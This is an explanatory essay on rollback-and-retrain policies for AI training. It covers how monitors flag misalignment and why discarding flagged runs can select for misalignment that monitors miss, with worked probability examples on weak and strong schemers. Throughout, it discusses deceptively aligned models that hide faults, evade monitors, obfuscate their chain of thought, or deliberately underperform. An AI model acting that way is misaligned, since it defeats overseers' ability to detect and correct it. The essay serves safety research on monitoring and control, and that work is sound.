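# Rollback-and-retrain policies and the selection of training paths that monitors miss

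## What happens when a monitor flags a training run

Under a rollback-and-retrain policy, developers inspect an AI model at intervals during training. If they find signs of misalignment, meaning goals or habits that they did not intend and would not accept, they return to a copy saved before the problem began and train again from there. The idea comes from AI safety research, where it appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon be able to prove a model is aligned and who would settle for detecting misaligned ones.

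To train a language model, developers adjust the weights of a neural network, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, in small steps meant to improve its score on some measure. They usually begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune its behavior with example answers or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying examples. A training run is one pass through such a procedure, from a starting state to a finished model. During a run, developers periodically save the weights as checkpoints. They can later do a rollback, which means returning to a checkpoint of the same run and training on from there, or a restart, which means discarding the run and beginning again.

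A monitor is any test that checks a model for signs of misalignment. It may examine the model's behaviour, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before an answer or action), or its activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input). A flag is a positive result from a monitor.

No monitor catches everything. Relative to any given monitor, then, some misalignment is detectable and some is undetectable. Suppose a developer discards every flagged run and keeps the first one that comes through clean. This policy gets rid of detectable misalignment, which is what it is for, and does nothing whatever about the undetectable kind. If the surviving model is misaligned, it is misaligned in a way that this monitor cannot see, however many runs the developer threw away to get it. The tendency of a filter to raise the share of whatever passes it is selection pressure,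 and here it favours runs that the monitor cannot read. (It favours sound runs too, which is the whole attraction.)

### Why look before training ends

If a developer waits to test the finished model, it may be harder to test than its earlier checkpoints were. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which argues for evaluating models across their whole life cycle, cites a measurement that Schoen and Nitishinskaya made on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. During a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that identifies a prompt as a possible test may behave better because of it, which makes a good result less informative. Developers also can't count on removing every bad influence before training. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviews its training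 environments for incentives to seek power, but according to the same paper it has not quantified how well its checks work, and some problematic environments got past them.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has a more basic reason for looking early. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he describes deceptive alignment as the source of most of the existential risk he sees in AI. A deceptively aligned model tries to look aligned during training because looking aligned serves some other goal it has. Hubinger thinks that once such a model is working out how to fool the inspector's tools, the inspector has more or less lost. Inspectors should therefore use their tools sooner, to steer training so that it never reaches that stage.

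This also makes the inspector's job smaller. Hubinger points out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that a guarantee of good behaviour need only cover the models that training could actually reach, not every conceivable model. An inspection method that a skilled deceiver would defeat is still good enough if it prevents training from producing one. The post includes an early rollback proposal, which supposes that an older, trusted version of the model can reliably oversee its successors for some number of training steps. Within that span, the older version runs a binary search over the saved checkpoints, repeatedly inspecting the middle one and keeping the half that must contain the change, until it finds where unacceptable behaviour began. A thousand checkpoints take about ten inspections. The developers then retrain from just before that point in a way that fixes the fault.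 The search assumes that a fault, once present, stays visible. If the model later learns to conceal it, the later checkpoints look clean and the search can miss where the fault began.

Hubinger proposes that the inspector look for a precursor to deception, since waiting for deception itself may be too late. A precursor is a less dangerous trait that must appear before deceptive behaviour can, and his usual example is the loss of myopia. A myopic model optimises only for the current step, so it has no reason to behave well now for the sake of a later opportunity. It must therefore stop being myopic before it can become deceptive, and an inspector who catches that change can prevent the deception.

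For this to work, training must not be able to jump from sound models to deceptive ones between two inspections. There must be a buffer of models that have the precursor but are not yet deceptive, and training within it must push models back towards the sound side. Hubinger describes how a buffer could fail. Early in training, a model may deceive so clumsily that the monitor catches it every time, and developers come to trust the monitor. Later, the model is competent enough to hide any new deception from the start, so the monitor never flags it. In another case, the monitor flags deception, training continues, and the flag disappears. Developers cannot tell from outside whether training removed the deception or taught the model to hide it. Hubinger therefore thinks training should avoid even detectable deception, which puts him somewhat at odds with anyone who plans to let misalignment arise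 and then correct it.

The essay *deep deceptiveness* challenges the idea that deception has precursors a monitor can look for. It imagines a system whose developers have trained it against every hint of deception. The system keeps acquiring general thinking skills, and because deceiving its developers would serve its objectives, those skills tend to recombine in ways that exploit this, even though no single skill looks deceptive. On this account, the only precursor is competence, which the developers want. Hubinger may also be too pessimistic about late inspection. An overseer trained specifically to detect deception might do well on finished models, at least while those models are not much cleverer than the overseer. Neither objection removes the case for looking early, but the first makes it much less clear what to look for.

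### Looking for transitions across checkpoints

Developmental interpretability studies whether usable precursors exist, which is partly an empirical question. Interpretability research examines what a network computes internally. The developmental branch compares checkpoints from a training run to find transitions, which are changes after which the model computes or behaves in a new way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods.

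The crudest way to detect a transition during training is to watch for a bump in the overall training loss, which measures the model's prediction error. Most transitions are too small to produce a visible bump, because the model learns many things at once and the loss averages over them. A measure of a single ability works better. Olsson and colleagues took the model's loss on the 500th token of a passage (a token is a word or a piece of one) and subtracted its loss on the 50th. The difference isolates how much the additional text improves the model's predictions. Across checkpoints, it changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences formed. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

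Other methods measure the network's internals. A progress measure is a number, computed from those internals, that rises steadily while a mechanism forms. In small networks learning modular arithmetic, accuracy on unseen problems stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply, but a progress measure shows the responsible mechanism growing throughout that period. Safety inspectors hope for this pattern, in which internal changes precede changes in behavior. Another quantity, the local learning coefficient, tracks the geometry of the loss around the current weights, roughly how much room there is to change them without increasing the loss. The curve of its estimated value over training bends at points that coincide with known developmental events.

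Barez and colleagues stress that nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers analyze the finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then trace the mechanism's growth through the saved checkpoints. A developer deciding whether to roll back has no finished mechanism to analyze. Nobody has yet shown that the local learning coefficient can predict a transition in advance.

### An internal signal ahead of a behavioural one

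One experiment shows an internal measure detecting a problem that a behavioural test misses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, examines how fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad material, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team took activations from GPT-4o before and after such training and used a sparse autoencoder to break them down into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for something recognisable. The most important feature responded in ordinary text to the speech of morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the malicious answers.

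They then fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. On a test of 44 prompts, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the test still showed 0% misalignment.

The comparison is between models fine-tuned on different shares of incorrect data, each measured at the end of its own fine-tuning. It shows that the feature is more sensitive than the test, but not whether the feature would rise early enough within a single run for anyone to act on it. Wang and colleagues also knew beforehand what kind of misalignment they were looking for and had prompts that reliably brought it out. They say a realistic audit may lack these advantages.

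In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and, every ten training steps, measured how far the activations had drifted along seven directions for traits such as harmlessness and power-seeking. The method needs little compute, and on datasets it had not seen, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised a flag no later than the checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the danger threshold. That count includes any runs in which the flag and the misbehaviour came at the same checkpoint, so it does not by itself show how much warning a developer would get. With frequent checkpoints, even a simultaneous flag may be enough to limit the damage, but it does not provide the buffer that Hubinger's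 argument depends on.

### The Bumpers loop

The best-known statement of rollback as a working strategy is *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman is writing about early AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as systems at the level of human experts in at least some key domains. He assumes that no deep theory of alignment will be ready by the time these systems arrive.

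The developers start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest. They audit it at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel, including interpretability tools and prompts that take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. If an audit raises a flag, they look for the proximate cause by reading the reinforcement learning logs, searching the training data, running the tests on a series of checkpoints, and perhaps setting up small experiments. In an easy case, the cause is a badly designed reward or a batch of poorly labelled data. They change whatever seems most likely to be responsible, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, and train again.

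They repeat all this until the model appears to be well aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment is so difficult. They continue monitoring after release, and if they see a serious warning sign, they go back to looking for a cause. The one exception is when a flag suggests that the monitors themselves no longer work, for example because the model is reasoning about how to evade several of them. In that case, they no longer retrain automatically.

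Bowman rests the strategy on two hypotheses. The first is that the loop will fairly probably converge, after a reasonably small number of rounds, on a model that shows no more warning signs. The second is that if the loop converges, the resulting model is very likely to be aligned. Developers can check the first hypothesis by running the loop, but this doesn't check the second, because the loop ends at the same point whether the misalignment is gone or only undetected. Bowman bases the second hypothesis on the number and variety of the monitors. He doesn't trust any single monitor, but he thinks a system not much smarter than its overseers would find it immensely difficult to evade half a dozen good ones at once, though he grants that repeated rounds put selection pressure on the tests.

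Barez and colleagues describe a more general version, in which developers decide in advance what range is acceptable for each measurement and what they will do if a checkpoint falls outside it. They report that no published system yet runs this full loop at scale.

### Four responses to a flag

A developer can respond to a flag in ways other than diagnosing the problem and rewinding the run, and the alternatives put different kinds of pressure on the monitor.

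The developer can stop training and either abandon the model or keep a checkpoint from before the problem appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests the second option on models fine-tuned with medical data. Training could be stopped early enough to keep eleven of the twelve models aligned, but not the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1.

The developer can instead penalise the flagged behaviour by including the monitor's verdict in the score that training optimises. Each update then pushes the weights towards behaviour that is less likely to be flagged. This can lead the model to behave well, but it can also lead to obfuscation, in which the misbehaviour continues undetected. Researchers have produced obfuscation by training models against monitors that read the chain of thought.

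A blind rerun is a rollback or restart in which the developer changes only the random draw, such as the order of the training data, and hopes for a better result. In an informed rerun, which Bowman recommends, the developer first changes the procedure based on what the monitor found. In both cases, the monitor's verdict is never part of the training score, but it determines which runs survive and, in an informed rerun, what the developer changes.

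These responses can overlap in practice. If the diagnosis is wrong and the change irrelevant, an informed rerun is no different from a blind one. And a developer who tries one change after another, keeping whichever makes the flag go away, is doing roughly what a penalty does at every training step, but manually and more slowly.

Reruns can select for models that monitors miss even when those models have no plan to evade them and no awareness that monitors exist. For example, a model that gives dangerous advice only on a topic no test covers will pass, while a model with the same fault in a well-tested area is discarded. Deliberate evasion requires far more of the model. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* reserves the word "deceptive" for models that have some grasp of how their own training works and use it to influence the result. A capable deceiver could pass on the very first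 run. Selection and deliberate evasion can also work together, since a policy that discards every deceiver it catches leaves behind the ones that are good at it, even if no model ever learns that the others existed.

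## How discarding flagged runs changes the odds

Selection is easiest to calculate when the developer starts each rerun without using anything from earlier runs, tests each finished model once, and keeps the first one that passes. Few real reruns would be this simple, but this case has exact answers, and most of the disagreement about discarding flagged runs already arises in it.

### A test that is right nine times out of ten

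In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing about AI alignment, Matt MacDermott imagines developers with a list of training ideas, most of them bad. A model trained with a randomly chosen idea has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. They discard any model that fails and pick again at random until one passes. That model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

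Out of a thousand such runs, about 100 produce aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 produce misaligned models. The test misses one in ten of these, so another 90 pass. Half of the 180 passing models are therefore aligned.

Stopping at the first pass gives the same answer as counting all the passes together. Each run has a 9% chance of being aligned and passing, and an 18% chance of passing at all. The chance that run k is the first to pass, and is also aligned, is 0.82^(k−1) × 0.09. Adding this up over every k gives 0.09/0.18, which is one half. A model that passes on the twentieth attempt is exactly as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first, because extra attempts raise the chances of getting an aligned model and a misaligned one in the same proportion.

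MacDermott compares this with penalising failure on the test during training. He supposes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that for any misaligned model that fails, another misaligned model with nearly the same weights passes. The penalty will then probably change a failing misaligned model's weights just enough for it to pass, leaving it misaligned. By the end of training every model passes, so a pass is no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned is back to 10%.

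The 50% result follows from the set-up by arithmetic, whereas the 10% result is a judgement about how training would respond to the penalty. MacDermott says nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path training takes.

### Why resampling escapes Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. MacDermott states this in terms of probabilities. Let A be the desired property, here alignment, and B the measure, here passing the test. Suppose P(A|B), the probability of A given B, is high. Someone who then optimises for B expects A to be just as likely, but often its probability is only P(A), the rate at which A occurs anyway. The optimisation has produced B in a way that has nothing to do with A, so the resulting cases differ from those that made B look like a good sign of A.

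Resampling from a fixed distribution until B holds can't make the probability of A anything other than P(A|B), because the accepted draw follows that distribution conditional on B.

In MacDermott's illustration, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and both test people by asking them to translate one English sentence into French. Alice stops people in the street and gives them the test. The first person who passes very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT. Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street, because his candidates can adapt to the test before they take it.

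A model trained against a monitor is like Bob's passer-by, although it need not know about any test, because the training updates adapt it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that the two figures differ because discarding a failed model, unlike training against the monitor, doesn't push the weights towards a nearby model that would pass.

Evolution accumulates small advantages because it breeds each generation from the survivors of the last. Independent training runs inherit nothing from earlier ones, so each restart has the same chance as the first run of producing misalignment that the monitor misses. Discarding flagged runs can therefore select undetectable misalignment only as often as training already produces it, and can't refine it from one run to the next.

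The comparison with ordinary machine learning supports MacDermott up to a point. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* likens Goodhart's law to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples in a way that fails on new ones. Developers detect overfitting with a validation set, made up of examples kept out of training. They compare many methods on the same validation set and can overfit to it, but MacDermott points out that in practice this is much less of a problem than overfitting to the training data. He also admits that the practice isn't pure resampling, because developers let earlier scores guide what they try next, which makes the runs dependent on one another, and they usually want the highest score they can get. A fixed pass mark is safer than seeking the highest score, because the first model over the mark is a typical passing model, while the best of a hundred comes from the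 extreme end of the range, where models that do well for the wrong reasons may be unusually common.

### How good the test has to be

An even chance of alignment is a large improvement on one in ten. It is still a frightening number for a model that someone is about to release. What the test contributes is easier to see with odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

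In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1:9 before the test. Aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned models 10%, so passing multiplies the odds by nine and makes them even. MacDermott also gives a harder case, in which only 1% of runs are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass. Passing then raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

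For a surviving model to be 90% likely to be aligned, the odds of alignment must reach 9 to 1. If the base rate of alignment is 10%, aligned models must pass the test 81 times as often as misaligned ones. If 90% of aligned models pass, then only about one in 90 misaligned models can pass. With a base rate of 1%, only about one in a thousand can.

A monitor that misses more misaligned models also ends the restarts sooner. With the good test, 18% of runs pass and the developers train five or six models on average. MacDermott doesn't specify the pass rates in the harder case, but if they are 90% for aligned models and 45% for misaligned ones, nearly half of all runs pass. The developers then usually finish within two or three attempts, with a model that is 98% likely to be misaligned. Quick convergence in Bowman's Bumpers loop could therefore mean that training mostly works or that the monitor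 mostly fails to catch misaligned models.

MacDermott accepts that anyone who expects numbers like those in the harder case should still find the situation bleak. He is arguing only against the view that developers who detect misalignment must either pause AI development, which he considers implausible, or train against the detector, which he considers doomed. Restarting is a third option, though it helps very little in the harder case.

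### Stopping compared with restarting

MacDermott calculates the chance that a released model is aligned, but not the chance that the developer would have released a misaligned model under some other policy. The more pessimistic argument starts with that second probability.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sorts the models that training might produce into three classes. Aligned models do what the developers want and are not deceptive. Weak schemers are misaligned and scheme in ways that the monitor detects at least some of the time (detectable misalignment), and strong schemers scheme in ways that evade it (undetectable misalignment). P(A), P(W) and P(S) are the probabilities that an unfiltered run ends in each class, which add up to 1.

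The post is about penalising flagged behaviour during training. In its simplest version, the penalty removes every weak schemer and has no other effect. Aligned models and strong schemers then share the whole probability in their original proportions, and the chance of a strong schemer becomes

P(S) / (P(A) + P(S)).

This is larger than P(S) whenever there were any weak schemers to remove. The post concludes that developers who aim to reduce existential risk should "approximately never" train against a scheming monitor, unless the training does something better than filtering.

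A real penalty is unlikely to filter so cleanly. In MacDermott's example, it turns weak schemers into strong ones instead of removing them. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that restarting training whenever the monitor detects scheming comes much closer to a clean filter. As long as the runs are independent, the results match the formula. So although the post introduces the formula for a penalty, it fits a blind restart better, and the worry about strong schemers applies to restarts as well.

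Suppose that 30% of runs are aligned, 60% are misaligned and get flagged by the monitor, and 10% are misaligned but get missed. The monitor never flags an aligned run. A cautious developer trains once and gives up if the run is flagged, while a more persistent one restarts, either a limited number of times or until a run passes.

| Policy | Releases an aligned model | Releases an undetectably misaligned model | Releases nothing |
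|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first flag | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Allow one restart | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Allow two restarts | 58.8% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| Restart until a run passes | 75% | 25% | 0% |

In every row, an aligned release is three times as likely as an undetectably misaligned one, so restarting doesn't change this ratio. Restarting lowers the chance of releasing nothing, and three quarters of that probability shifts to releasing an aligned model and one quarter to releasing an undetectably misaligned one. Compared with a developer who stops at the first flag, one who restarts until a run passes is two and a half times as likely to release an aligned model, and the same is true for an undetectably misaligned model.

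An optimist and a pessimist can therefore both be right about the same policy. A model that passes is 75% likely to be aligned whether it came from the first run or the fifth, so restarting doesn't make it any less trustworthy. But restarting raises the chance of releasing an undetectably misaligned model from 10% to 25%, because the developer now always releases something. MacDermott's own example has the same structure. With one run and no restart, the developers have a 9% chance of releasing an aligned model and a 9% chance of releasing a misaligned one. Restarting until a model passes raises both to 50%.

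Whether restarting is worthwhile depends on how good or bad the outcomes are. Let v be the benefit of releasing an aligned model and c the harm of releasing an undetectably misaligned one, each measured against releasing nothing. Stopping at the first flag has an expected value of 0.3v − 0.1c. Restarting until a run passes has an expected value of 0.75v − 0.25c, which is two and a half times as much. Restarting therefore magnifies the expected gain or loss without changing its sign. On these numbers, someone who thinks c is more than three times v should object to restarting, but they should object just as much to releasing a model that passed on its first run.

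That conclusion leaves out the cost of the runs and the developer's other options after a flag. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets aside the option of studying the evidence and changing the training process, though it says in a footnote that this would ideally come first. If a developer would otherwise diagnose the fault, the alternative to restarting blindly is a rerun informed by the diagnosis, which may have better odds.

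Assuming a perfect monitor is another simplification. The post defines a weak schemer as one that gets caught at least some of the time, so it may pass any given inspection. If the monitor catches nine in ten of the detectably misaligned runs, then 6% of all runs are detectably misaligned but pass. Restarting until a run passes now produces an aligned model about 65% of the time, an undetectably misaligned one 22% of the time, and a detectably misaligned one that the monitor missed 13% of the time. The ratio of aligned to undetectably misaligned models is still three to one.

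### What better training would have to achieve

Developers who train against a monitor hope that the lesson will generalise, so that some runs that would have ended in detectable misalignment end in alignment instead. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* measures this with a generalisation coefficient, R. R is the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training against the monitor, divided by the same ratio without that training. The training favours aligned models if R is above 1 and strong schemers if R is below 1. R might fall below 1 when the model can learn to fool the monitor.

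An R above 1 isn't enough to reduce the absolute chance of a strong schemer, because removing the weak schemers still leaves probability that has to go somewhere. Once they are gone, the chance of a strong schemer is 1 / (1 + R × P(A)/P(S)). This is no larger than the original P(S) when P(S) + R × P(A) is at least 1. Since P(A), P(W) and P(S) add up to 1, the condition becomes

R ≥ 1 + P(W)/P(A).

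If 30% of runs are aligned and 60% are detectably misaligned, R must be at least 3. When R is 3, the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers rises from 3:1 to 9:1. The chance of a strong schemer stays at 10%, and all 60 percentage points from weak schemers go to aligned models.

A blind restart has an R of 1 because it doesn't change how training works, and both aligned models and strong schemers always pass the monitor. (If the monitor flags some aligned models by mistake, R falls slightly, to the share of aligned models that pass.) So a blind restart can never meet the condition if the monitor ever finds anything, as in the table.

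An informed rerun might do better. If the developers' change doubled the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers (R = 2), restarting until a run passes would yield a strong schemer about 14% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind restart and 10% for stopping. A penalty or a change of procedure beats a blind restart whenever R is above 1, but in this case R must be above 3 to beat stopping, judged only by the chance of a strong schemer.

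R is 0.1 under MacDermott's assumption that the test is easy to circumvent. Among his unfiltered runs, 10% are aligned and 9% are misaligned in a way the test misses. After training against the test, 10% are aligned and 90% are misaligned in a way it misses. The ratio of aligned runs to undetected misaligned runs therefore falls from 10:9 to 10:90, a tenth of what it was.

The condition implies that developers should be more cautious about training against the monitor the more often it flags runs. More examples of bad behaviour teach the model more precisely what to avoid, but they also specify more precisely which failures the monitor can detect. The post distinguishes between many flagged examples from one checkpoint, which training might correct, and flags spread across many checkpoints. In the second case, some of the models would probably become strong schemers under the training pressure.

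The post's example uses nearly the same numbers. Developers run a monitor on several checkpoints trained in roughly the same way, such as failed release candidates, and it flags about 60% of them. They are willing to assume that strong scheming is less than 10% likely at this level of capability, so at least 30% must be aligned and R must be about 3. They have little evidence that their training generalises that well, so they don't train against the monitor.

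These results depend mostly on the assumption about strong schemers, which developers can't check with the monitor. It shows only that 40% of the runs are clean. If 20% of all runs are aligned and 20% are undetectably misaligned, blind restarts end in alignment half the time instead of three quarters, and R would have to reach 4 for restarting to beat stopping. If only 10% are aligned and 30% are undetectably misaligned, restarts end in alignment 25% of the time and R would have to reach 7. A developer would see the same flags in all of these cases. The reader who suggested restarts also points out that nobody can build a model organism (an example deliberately made for study) of a strong schemer as the framework defines it, because anything the developers could recognise as one would count as a weak schemer. The same reader thinks the boundary between weak and strong schemers is fuzzier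 in practice and depends on effort, clues and luck, which leaves some room for research.

R is hard to measure too. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests building several monitors whose errors are unrelated, training against some and checking the result with the others. Another commenter on the post replies that developers don't currently have enough unrelated monitors to do this. The commenter also worries that training against a monitor makes it useless for measurement, and that companies would be tempted to declare success because the chain of thought now looks nice. The post still supports training against some flagged examples, particularly for failures that are frequent and individually minor, such as a model deliberately underperforming. But it concedes that developers using the framework would still rely on a gut feeling, now about how well training will generalise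 rather than whether to train. That seems fair, since the formula is more useful for ruling out bad arguments than for deciding whether to train.

The number of weak schemers can matter as well as the chance of a strong one. According to the post, a developer about to hand everything over to an AI might want to remove as many weak schemers as possible, since even a weak schemer would then be an existential risk. The post also gives two reasons to leave weak schemers alone when training would meet the condition. They can demonstrate the danger to others, and if weak and strong scheming tend to occur together, the number of weak schemers is a clue to the number of strong ones.

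### A reply to MacDermott

Blind restarts keep the original mix of runs and remove only the part that the monitor can detect. MacDermott treats this as an advantage over training against the monitor. In a LessWrong comment, the pseudonymous user dil-leik-og objected that the original mix has no special status. Training always optimises something, and whatever it optimises may already be correlated with the test, so the commenter saw no clear reason to think the existing correlation is the right one to keep.

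The longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, calls any measurable stand-in for alignment a proxy and argues that developers should train on some proxies and hold others in reserve. It uses the same odds formula as MacDermott's example, which multiplies the starting odds of alignment by the ratio of pass rates, but lets both terms depend on the training method. Training on a proxy usually makes it a worse test, which lowers the ratio, but may also make alignment more common to begin with, which raises the starting odds. Whether to train on a proxy therefore depends on how the product of the two changes.

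In MacDermott's example, 10% of runs are aligned, so the starting odds of alignment are 1 to 9. Resampling multiplies those odds by nine, which makes them even. If training on the test makes it useless, every model passes, and passing leaves the odds unchanged. Training then matches resampling only if it raises the share of aligned runs from 10% to 50%. MacDermott rules this out by assuming that the share stays at 10%.

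The reply describes one way the odds of getting an honest model could rise. Developers ask a weak early model whether it is aligned, and restart until it says yes. They then train it on a curriculum designed to make gaining intelligence easy for honest models and hard for dishonest ones, and penalise any answer that denies being aligned. By the end, the question no longer tests alignment, because a sufficiently clever model of either kind will say yes. But the early selection and the curriculum may have made an honest model more likely. This works only if someone can design such a curriculum, and the reply doesn't show how.

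Its objection to MacDermott's picture of neighbouring models is stronger. Where training goes depends not only on how close a failing misaligned model is to a passing one, but also on how the two score on the rest of the training objective. A one-unit penalty for failing will change little if the failing model already scores ten units higher on the rest of the objective, but it could well move the model to its passing neighbour if the two score equally. This balance matters throughout training, and a proxy that is useless at the end may have pushed the model in a good direction early on, before its values had settled.

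In the reply's example, each run costs $10 billion and the organisation is willing to discard several before it gives up on the policy. With MacDermott's test, three runs yield at least one pass only 45% of the time. A developer who can afford only three runs will often have no passing run, and may release a failed one anyway. If so, how reliably a pass indicates alignment matters less than the chance that any single run is aligned. The reply also suggests that developers who do resample would probably do better to resample early, while the model is too weak to get around the test, which agrees with Hubinger's reasons for inspecting before training ends.

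The reply works against a blanket rule against training on proxies. Developers already do this, because, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out, the leading methods reward outputs that look good to a human or an AI judge. MacDermott's 10% would already reflect such training, and nobody proposes stopping it to keep the judge's opinion as an untouched test. But the reply doesn't affect his result about resampling, and it gives no evidence that training on any particular misalignment detector would raise the share of aligned models enough to make up for losing the detector as a test. Developers couldn't use that detector to measure the improvement, since almost every model would now pass it.

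Both calculations also assume independent trials, which *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* itself calls very unrealistic.

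## What changes when the new run is not independent of the old one

Developers who restart after a flag usually keep most of the same pretraining data and rewards, along with their own habits and blind spots. If they roll back, they also keep part of the model. If they study the flag before trying again, the old run also influences the new one. The runs are therefore not independent, and a pass on the twentieth attempt may mean less than a pass on the first.

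### A recipe of unknown quality

The developers in MacDermott's example know that 10% of their runs will be aligned, but real developers don't know their rate. A commenter on his post expected training ideas to succeed or fail together, since there is a decent chance that alignment is easy and many ideas work, and a decent chance that it is hard and almost none do. If so, a flag on one run is also evidence about whether the next will be aligned.

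This example uses invented figures. A developer's recipe is everything about its training procedure that stays the same from run to run. The recipe is equally likely to be good or bad, and the developer can't tell which. Under a good recipe, 90% of runs are aligned, 9% are detectably misaligned and 1% are undetectably misaligned. Under a bad one, the figures are 10%, 81% and 9%. The monitor flags every detectably misaligned run and nothing else. The developer restarts with the same recipe until a run passes, and the runs are independent apart from sharing the recipe.

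A flag is nine times as likely under the bad recipe as under the good one. After one flag, the odds are therefore nine to one that the recipe is bad, and after two they are 81 to one. The eventual pass counts somewhat in the recipe's favour, because 91% of runs pass under the good recipe and only 19% under the bad one. After n flags and then a pass, the chance that the passing run is undetectably misaligned is

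(0.01 + 0.09 × 9ⁿ) ÷ (0.91 + 0.19 × 9ⁿ).

| Flags before the first pass | Chance that the recipe is good | Chance that the passing run is undetectably misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 9% |
| 1 | 35% | 31% |
| 2 | 6% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 47% |

The last column approaches 9/19, or about 47%, the figure for someone who already knows the recipe is bad. If the developer picked a recipe independently for each run, a passing run would have a 9% chance of being undetectably misaligned, regardless of how many earlier runs were flagged. Repeated flags are evidence against the run that finally passes only because it shares a recipe with the runs that failed.

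When runs are not independent, restarting can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. With independent runs and known rates, it only magnified whichever one the developer already faced. The first run is ten times as likely to end in alignment as in undetectable misalignment, but that ratio falls to 2.2 for the next run after one flag and to 1.2 after two. If a developer thinks releasing an undetectably misaligned model would do five times as much harm as releasing an aligned one would do good, it should release a model that passes first time but should not try the same recipe again after a single flag.

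The example assumes that a recipe which produces more visible misalignment also produces a worse ratio of aligned models to undetectably misaligned ones. That is plausible, but a developer may be less sure of the monitor than of the recipe, in which case flags can be reassuring. Suppose that half of all runs are misaligned, and that the monitor is equally likely to catch 90% of these or only 10%. A model that passes on the first run has a 33% chance of being misaligned. For a model that passes after one flagged run, the chance falls to 15%, and after two it falls to 10%, because every flag is evidence that the monitor works. A developer who already trusts the monitor, having tested it on deliberately misaligned models, should instead treat the flags mostly as evidence about the recipe.

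### Going back only part of the way

A rollback saves money compared with a restart, and under some assumptions it also weakens the selection of undetectable misalignment.

In a second invented example, training has ten stages, and the developer inspects the model after each one. In each stage, a sound run has a 20% chance of a transition to misalignment that the monitor detects, a 1% chance of one that it misses, and a 79% chance of staying sound. After a missed transition, the monitor never flags the run. These chances are the same at every stage and don't change when the developer replays a stage.

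Suppose the developer goes back one stage at each flag and replays that stage until it passes. Out of every 80 passes from a sound checkpoint, 79 leave the run sound and one contains a transition that the monitor missed. The chance of staying sound through all ten stages is (79/80)¹⁰, or 88.2%, so training ends in undetected misalignment 11.8% of the time.

A developer who restarts from the beginning at each flag needs a run that gets through all ten stages without one. The chance that a run does this and stays sound is 0.79¹⁰, or 9.5%. It can also slip out of sight in the first stage, with probability 1%, or stay sound for one stage and slip in the second, with probability 0.79 × 1%, and so on. Adding up all ten possibilities gives

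0.01 × (1 − 0.79¹⁰) ÷ 0.21 = 4.3%.

In total, 13.8% of runs pass, and 4.3% of all runs pass with unseen misalignment. Restarting until a run passes therefore ends in unseen misalignment 31% of the time.

Full restarts do worse because they favor hidden runs over sound ones. A run that becomes hidden from the monitors in the first stage is certain to finish, while a run that is still sound after that stage has only a 12% chance of remaining sound and unflagged to the end. If it fails in the ninth stage, the developer discards eight good stages and the next run faces every risk again. The one-stage rollback keeps those eight stages. It also requires less training, about 12 stages on average compared with 33 for full restarts.

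The gap between 11.8% and 31% depends entirely on the assumption that an unseen transition makes a run immune to later flags. If a run with an unseen fault still has the usual 20% chance per stage of developing a visible one, both policies end in unseen misalignment 11.8% of the time. Immunity is a reasonable assumption for a model that deliberately conceals everything its developers would object to, but much less so for a model that gives dangerous advice on one untested topic, since the monitor may still flag it for something else.

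Immunity also makes rollback look safer than it may be. If the monitor can flag only runs that were sound until the latest stage, then every flag means that the previous checkpoint was sound. In practice, a detectable trait may arise in one stage but not be flagged until after the next. A developer who then goes back one stage returns to a checkpoint that already has the trait. Retraining from there brings the flag back, and the developer returns to the same checkpoint again.

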